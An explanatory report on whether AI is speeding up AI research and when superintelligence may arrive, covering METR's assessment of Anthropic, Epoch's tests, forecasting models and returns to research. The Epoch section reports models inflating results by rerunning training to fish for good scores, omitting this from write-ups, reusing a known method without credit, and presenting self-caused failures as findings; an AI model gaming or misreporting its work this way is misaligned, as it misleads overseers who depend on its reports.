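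The published conclusion is therefore an expert judgement that outsiders cannot reproduce. It still deserves considerable weight, because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and could disclose when a finding depended on something Anthropic had removed. Mowshowitz also says that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its members were not confirming what they already believed. But the hidden evidence may not be decisive, since METR acknowledges that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

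METR also disclosed pressures on its independence. It could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped to show whether alignment research was getting its share of the acceleration.

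Anthropic's public and private statements show why outside access matters. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

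A factor of two is also part of Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra interprets the November assessment to mean that Anthropic has now crossed it. In its stock-market filing, the company said more cautiously that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had objected that the company overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automated research.

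### Anthropic's estimate of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate measures Claude's share of the work, not how much it sped the work up. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

Anthropic used ratings from its own models to produce this figure, so 26 percent may be too high if the models overrate their own contribution. The rise from 1 percent is somewhat more informative, because a constant bias would not explain it. The figure also does not mean that Claude could do a quarter of the research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" in that direction.

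### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, where length is how long the task would take a human expert. In early 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to a test suite with few tasks left that models couldn't do. Few of its tasks were very long, and for many of the long ones METR had to guess how much time people would need. This problem gets worse as models improve, because timing experts on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive.

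METR updated the measure on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

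Judgement is hard to measure because grading it also takes judgement. A computer can check thousands of programs overnight, but a researcher has to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether it would teach anyone anything. Companies have the same difficulty. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had become less confident that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

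### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

One measure that models can't max out in the same way is pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Loss measures how badly it does on text it has not seen. OpenAI's figures are for log-perplexity, a common form of loss:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next)

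A perfect predictor would score zero. Real text is never fully predictable, so the lowest achievable score is above zero, but even a very good model can usually improve a little.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his post. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by roughly 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the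 second. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, since each further increase in compute normally produces a smaller reduction in loss.

The acceleration may reflect OpenAI catching up after a stall in pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), another LessWrong user, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the stall made the earlier line unusually flat, and the catch-up made the later one unusually steep. The data show that OpenAI's base models are now improving quickly, but they are poor evidence that AI caused the improvement or that the pace will last.

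Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on AI development.

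The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss data broke from their trend but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index did. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesised that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning, and that loss doesn't capture this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this hypothesis, the loss data give only weak support to the claim that AI progress as a whole has sped up.

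### Tests of whole research projects

Epoch AI has tested more directly whether AI can do research from start to finish. In October 2026 it published InnovationEval, a test in which a model has to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch chose models that had never seen the SDPO paper and cut them off from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and try again.

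Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of it, but made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the task's rules reduces the figure to 15 percent. Sol also seems to have achieved this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance.

Both models nevertheless overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would have to check all such research, which would reduce the benefit of automating it. The problem is more serious in alignment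 research, where a false result could persuade a company that an unsafe system is safe.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO from memory, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. So besides having trouble coming up with ideas, the models lacked the skill or persistence to make a known good idea work.

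InnovationEval is a single, demanding task. Epoch chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human researchers given 3,000 processor-hours would not have matched it either. A model that fails the test can't reliably match a good published result, but it may still be useful in a laboratory. Owen and Bye emphasise that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

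Epoch's other test uses its own everyday work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Graders mark the output against the criteria they would apply to an employee, and 100 percent means that Epoch could hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have had to reject or revise the output on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

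Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the ECI. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ considerably in how well they do a job. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's 26 percent.

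### Fast gains and weak judgement

These results are compatible with METR's because benchmarks and research projects test different things. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. In its analysis of the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI said that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Benchmarks contain mostly tasks that are easy to grade, so they measure the abilities that training improves fastest.

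An internal Anthropic test shows how fast those abilities can grow. Each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster, and every attempt gets a numerical score. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. InnovationEval also gives a numerical score, but the model first has to decide which of many possible ideas to use its limited computing time on.

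AI can speed up research without having good judgement, as long as people supply it. Suppose a researcher spends 60 percent of the week implementing experiments and 40 percent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes implementation ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the same work takes 46 percent of a week, so output rises to about 2.2 times its previous level. Even instant implementation would raise it to only 2.5 times.

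That limit is hard to reconcile with the tenfold gain that Cotra infers, unless AI also helps with decisions or reduces the need for them. Faster implementation may reduce that need. A researcher who once had to pick the best two of ten ideas can now try all ten, given enough computing power. This fits what the Anthropic researcher told METR about trying far more ideas. Good choices still matter most for the largest experiments, because no company can afford to run those ten times.

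The evidence suggests that AI is much closer to the Automated Coder milestone than to Superhuman AI Researcher, which requires better research taste than the models have shown. Further progress may be uneven, because a model that meets 65 percent of the criteria for a task still needs a person to find and fix its mistakes, while one that meets all of them can take over the task completely. Epoch has removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its own work.

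The main question the public evidence can't settle is whether the same will soon happen with research decisions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind that conclusion.

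## How are dates for superintelligence worked out?

Forecasters usually date superintelligence by extrapolating a measurable quantity that rises as AI improves. They estimate how fast it is rising, decide what level would mean that a milestone such as the Automated Coder (AC) or the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) had arrived, and calculate when the quantity will reach that level. Others survey experts or rely on their own judgement. The central dates published in 2026 range from early 2027 for SAR to 2050 for a broad form of AGI.

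### Extending the length of task AI can complete

For several years the usual starting point was METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives a model's chance of success at each task length, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The usual horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The AI Futures Project uses the 80 percent horizon, which is shorter, to judge when AI could replace programmers.

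If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time left until it reaches a target is:

months left = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo now expected an AC to need an 80 percent horizon of one year, and put the doubling time at 4 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced that month, had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 9.3 times, which takes 37 months and gives a date of May 2029.

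Kokotajlo previously assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, which would delay the date to July 2030. His earlier target of three years of work, triple the current one, would add only six months at the current, faster pace. The target has less effect because tripling it adds fewer than two doublings, while a slower pace lengthens every doubling.

Estimates of the doubling time have fallen. METR's original figure was 7 months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) calculated 131 days for the period since 2023, or growth of nearly 7 times a year. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Companies can't keep multiplying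 their spending on reinforcement learning as quickly as they could when it was a small part of the total.

Each doubling could also take less time than the last. An AI that can work for a month without getting stuck may already have most of the skills it needs to work for a year. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the AC was mid-2028, about a year earlier than steady doubling gives. This assumption can change the date a lot. One user of the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model made the horizon grow at a steady exponential rate with training compute, and got an AC date of 2042. Epoch AI tested several curves, including one that keeps getting steeper, by how well each predicted data that wasn't used to fit it. The best fit for the time horizon was two straight trends with a break between them, which looks more like a single change of pace than continual acceleration.

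The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer than METR's figure on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, and two or three times shorter on a random selection of an AI company's internal tasks. A model with a measured horizon of 12 hours might therefore manage six weeks of easily checked work but only four to six hours of the company's internal work. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it takes almost two years to grow from the lower figure to the higher one.

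By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer preferred this method. Its forecasters didn't know what horizon would correspond to an AC, or whether any finite horizon would. METR had also warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, though it added much longer tasks in November.

### Extending uplift

The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that what remains grows exponentially:

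months left = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20 for the AC. The doubling time applies to uplift minus one, which has to rise from 1 to 19. Starting in mid-August 2026, uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028. It would pass 20 in May 2028, after 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time moves the date as follows.

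| Current uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 | December 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

Each of these inputs is defensible. The target of 32 comes from the AI Futures Project's full model. The current uplift of 4 is the average Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, and 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in a study of software developers. METR thought its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which complicates any measure based on time.

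The doubling time is the least certain input. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend and might not be repeated. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress was slower.

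Surveys of staff probably exaggerate uplift, but a constant exaggeration has a limited effect on the forecast. If engineers report an uplift of 4 when the true figure is 2, the reported gain (3) is three times the true gain (1). If the gain doubles every 5 months, the forecast will be about eight months too early. An exaggeration that grows as people become more enthusiastic is worse, because it also makes the doubling time look too short.

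The August update added a similar method based on revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a forecaster can guess how much revenue the company would have when an AC arrives, convert that to an ECI score, and estimate when AI will reach it. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers. Kokotajlo got similar dates from the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods, which he found somewhat reassuring. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledged they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

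### Extending the share of research that AI does

A more direct approach is to track how much of a company's research AI already does. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. These two figures allow a rough projection. If the share grows in a straight line, by about 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100 percent in February 2028. If it follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near the top, it reaches 95 percent around March 2027.

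The two curves differ by nearly a year, and neither accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the rest. Even if Claude led 100 percent of the work, Anthropic might still need its researchers, because people still supervise the work Claude leads. If automation led people to spend more time checking AI's work, Claude's share could rise quickly while the need for staff fell slowly.

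### Simulating the feedback between AI and research

All these extrapolations leave out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, which should make the trends steeper. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates this in three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates research taste, and finally drives an intelligence explosion.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. As effective compute rises, AI can do more coding tasks, so the company can build and run experiments faster. For a given level of research taste and computing power for experiments, this faster work improves the software, which raises effective compute again. Since August 2026, the model has also included the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits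 from better software. This change makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Many of the inputs are guesses, such as how quickly research taste improves or how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. The forecasters therefore give each input a range, run the simulation many times with different values and count how often a milestone arrives by each date. This produces a probability distribution over dates, which is valid only if AI development works the way the model assumes.

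Revising a forecasting model can move its dates by years even if nothing in the world has changed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December version put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's assessment of Anthropic later suggested that this speedup was high.

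The forecasters adjust the model's output. In August, Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He noted that a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model's date, from December 2028 to 2030, now looked right. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have another check that doesn't need the model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with their published scenario and found that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

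### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues based the change mainly on one number, a 1.7-fold acceleration in AI progress due to AI itself. A simple calculation from METR's figures, a 1.9-fold pace and an 80 percent share for AI, gives the same result:

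AI-driven acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

METR puts the overall pace at between 1.3 and 3, so with the same 80 percent share, the AI-driven part is between about 1.2 and 2.6.

A 1.7-fold acceleration surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. In August they had thought that real progress was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. On the new measure, it was five months ahead of the scenario.

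They then estimated a date for SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) | The model's structure is right, although its forecast was wrong |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace but doesn't speed up further |
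| Extending the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The earlier date assumes no meaningful automation a year ago |
| Extending Anthropic's levels of research automation | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks are no harder to automate |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | During 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff reports are accurate and growth is exponential |

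The forecasters got the February date by discarding the existing simulations that didn't match METR's result and looking at when SAR arrived in the rest. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically sound and the original inputs were too cautious. But so few simulations matched that the date depends on unusual combinations of inputs. And if the model leaves out the true cause of the acceleration, the remaining simulations match for the wrong reason.

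In the median surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to believe, because in Epoch AI's tests that autumn, models failed to invent a good training method and misread their own experiments. However, Halstead cited preliminary results in August that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

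Lifland and colleagues tried a second filter, which kept simulations in which the AI-driven acceleration was only 1.2-fold in May 2026. This moved the dates later, because the acceleration was growing more slowly in those simulations.

Taking everything together, all the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

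The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They suspected that staff reports of uplift were too optimistic, but most of their simple extrapolations ignored any further speed-up from automation, which would make the dates too late. They also tried to find out why their model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusion.

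The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's assessment or on other data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, or METR misjudged it, most of the dates in the table would be wrong in the same direction.

### Objections to the November update

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind about what they implied. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that AI probably caused much less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

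One reason is experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experimental compute. Tadepalli calculates that if experimental compute had grown to twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to give them more compute.

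The other reason is that the reported productivity gains seem too large. Tadepalli had earlier explained most of the acceleration by supposing that AI made each researcher 7 times as fast. In the model he used, making every researcher 7 times as fast is worth much more than having 7 times as many researchers. It implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best AI, and he doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers, and the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, or 30 percent of their team's compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, that implies the AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times as fast, and progress as a whole 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

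The OpenAI figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because the researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI. It also describes a different company. But asking people what they would sacrifice is a better test than asking how many times faster they feel, because it makes them consider the whole job and not just the tasks that went well. Tadepalli estimates that the true uplift was somewhat higher than OpenAI's survey implies, but not much higher.

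If he is right, the February 2027 date loses its basis, because the filtered simulations depend on AI having caused most of the acceleration. The straight-line extension of research taste would still give the second half of 2027, because it requires only that progress continues at its recent pace, whatever the cause. But if that pace came from something that soon runs out, such as a one-off expansion of experimental compute, the later date would be in doubt too.

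Other responses were closer to the AI Futures Project's. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards the assessment as strong evidence for shorter timelines, because AI was already speeding up research more, and improving faster, than he had realised. Mowshowitz put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, but not far below. He said that if nobody slowed development, it would be surprising, though not shocking, for nothing close to SAR to exist by the end of 2028.

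### Surveys and prediction markets

For the largest recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked panelists to predict when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

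The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, while the superforecasters reached 50 percent at 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 percent gives overall chances of roughly 20, 40 and 60 percent by those same dates, so AGI becomes more likely than not closer to 2057 than to 2050. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

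Survey respondents can draw on knowledge that no extrapolation includes, such as how slowly industries change or how often promising technologies stall, but they don't have to make their answers consistent. The same experts gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would affect society at least as much as agriculture did. That is hard to reconcile with only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, unless AI could transform society without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI.

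The panel's near-term forecasts also imply a slowdown. When the survey opened, the longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is one doubling every 7 months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert expected this only by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. METR published its measurement of Mythos Preview, just over 3 hours, three days before the survey closed, so many panelists probably answered without knowing about it.

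Prediction markets are an alternative that updates continuously. A contract might pay one dollar if AGI arrives by a certain year, and a price of 30 cents would suggest a probability of about 30 percent. As with surveys, the date depends on the wording. Prices for distant dates can also be too low, because traders have to tie up their money. At 5 percent interest, a dollar paid in ten years is worth 61 cents today, so even a trader certain of the outcome might not bid higher. Someone who expects superintelligence to make money worthless or to kill them has little reason to bet on it.

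### The judgement of people building AI

Two of DeepMind's founders expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed the demanding test of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI only has to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, so both forecasts could be right if it arrived in 2027 and Hassabis's AGI followed in 2029.

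Legg's estimate is less aggressive than the AI Futures Project's, although his 65 percent also matches the top of its range for TED-AI. TED-AI is a far harder milestone, because an AI that could do what an ordinary person can do at a desk might still fall well short of the best surgeon's diagnoses or the best mathematician's proofs.

People inside AI companies can see unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors believe that AGI is near, so there is reason to be cautious about their forecasts. However, company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

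Individual forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracked a group of them and found that only one, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. This need not be a mistake, since people who respond to the same news should often move in the same direction. But it means ten forecasters who have all shortened their timelines aren't ten separate pieces of evidence.

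### Why the dates are decades apart

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from comparing different milestones. SAR concerns only AI research, while the panel's AGI has to outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that was superb at research but poor at negotiating or teaching could be a SAR years before it met the panel's definition.

The definitions explain much less of the gap between TED-AI and the panel's AGI. TED-AI has to match the best experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile, so on ability alone TED-AI should usually come later. The panel's definition also requires that the system be on sale under a price cap and that most panelists agree it qualifies. These requirements might delay the panel's AGI by a few years, but they can't plausibly delay it by twenty.

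The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment and might give earlier dates now. But in April 2026, just before the survey, Kokotajlo's median for the AC was already mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates by a year or more, so most of the gap existed before the November news.

The forecasts also make different assumptions about politics. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, while panelists could allow for regulation, war or public opposition. A forecaster who expected a long pause could agree with the AI Futures Project about the technology and still give a much later date. Such events are also harder to predict. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters with good records on AI earned them mainly by predicting technical progress, and have done worse on politics and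 economics.

The groups also draw on different kinds of people. The AI Futures Project's forecasters study AI progress full time, and they had already concluded that it could be very fast before they joined the project or built its models. The panel includes many people who know more about labour markets or public policy than about training language models. Specialists may see a trend sooner, but people who already expect short timelines are also more likely to specialise in forecasting them.

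The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether recent progress will carry over to work that is hard to check. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, which a SAR can do quickly. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually reject this step, because they expect AI to need data from outside AI research that is slow to gather. A SAR could write a better training algorithm overnight, but it might still need years of results from patients, courts or factories to learn medicine, law or manufacturing. METR's assessment covers only the automation of AI research, so someone who expects progress to stall once that is automated can accept METR's findings and still expect superintelligence to take decades.

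## How long from automated AI research to superintelligence?

Estimates of the time between automated AI research and superintelligence range from less than a year to several decades. They differ mainly because nobody knows whether automated researchers would find improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. If they did, AI progress would keep accelerating even without more chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, progress would speed up at first and then gradually slow down.

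### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), uses it for all its research and buys no more chips. Let A be its software efficiency, meaning how much research the same chips can do compared with the day the SAR took over. When A doubles, the company effectively has twice as many automated researchers. They don't make progress twice as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work, and they also run out of easy ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, a gain that a company can make only once.

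A simple equation combines these effects:

growth rate of A = k × A^(a − b)

Here k sets the starting pace, a measures how much extra research effort helps, and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A takes as long as the previous one divided by 2^(a − b), so doublings get faster if a is larger than b. The results below assume the first doubling takes four months.

| a − b | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
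|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 days | 19 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 40 months |
| −0.3 | 26 months | about 10 years |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. If algorithms were previously improving threefold a year, that gain would have taken a little over six years. Tom Davidson mentions a rumour of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies, and at that rate it would have taken three years. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a SAR from superintelligence, so the equation alone can't give a date.

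With a − b at 0.3, the equation also produces infinitely many doublings within about 21 months. Real software would reach some physical limit first, and an explosion that started close to the limit would be short. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, discusses one estimate of the limit, an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts this estimate, which relies on extending a known rule about model size and training data.

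### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio r = a ÷ b, because historical data can reveal the ratio more easily than either number alone. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, then:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

An r above 1 means that progress accelerates. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold, and that research staff has grown by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Erdil and colleagues.

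| Field | Estimated by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below it, and the timeline depends heavily on the true value. If a is 0.6 and the first doubling again takes four months, Tadepalli's central estimate gives ten doublings in about three years. The top of its range gives 17 months, and the bottom gives about 80 years.

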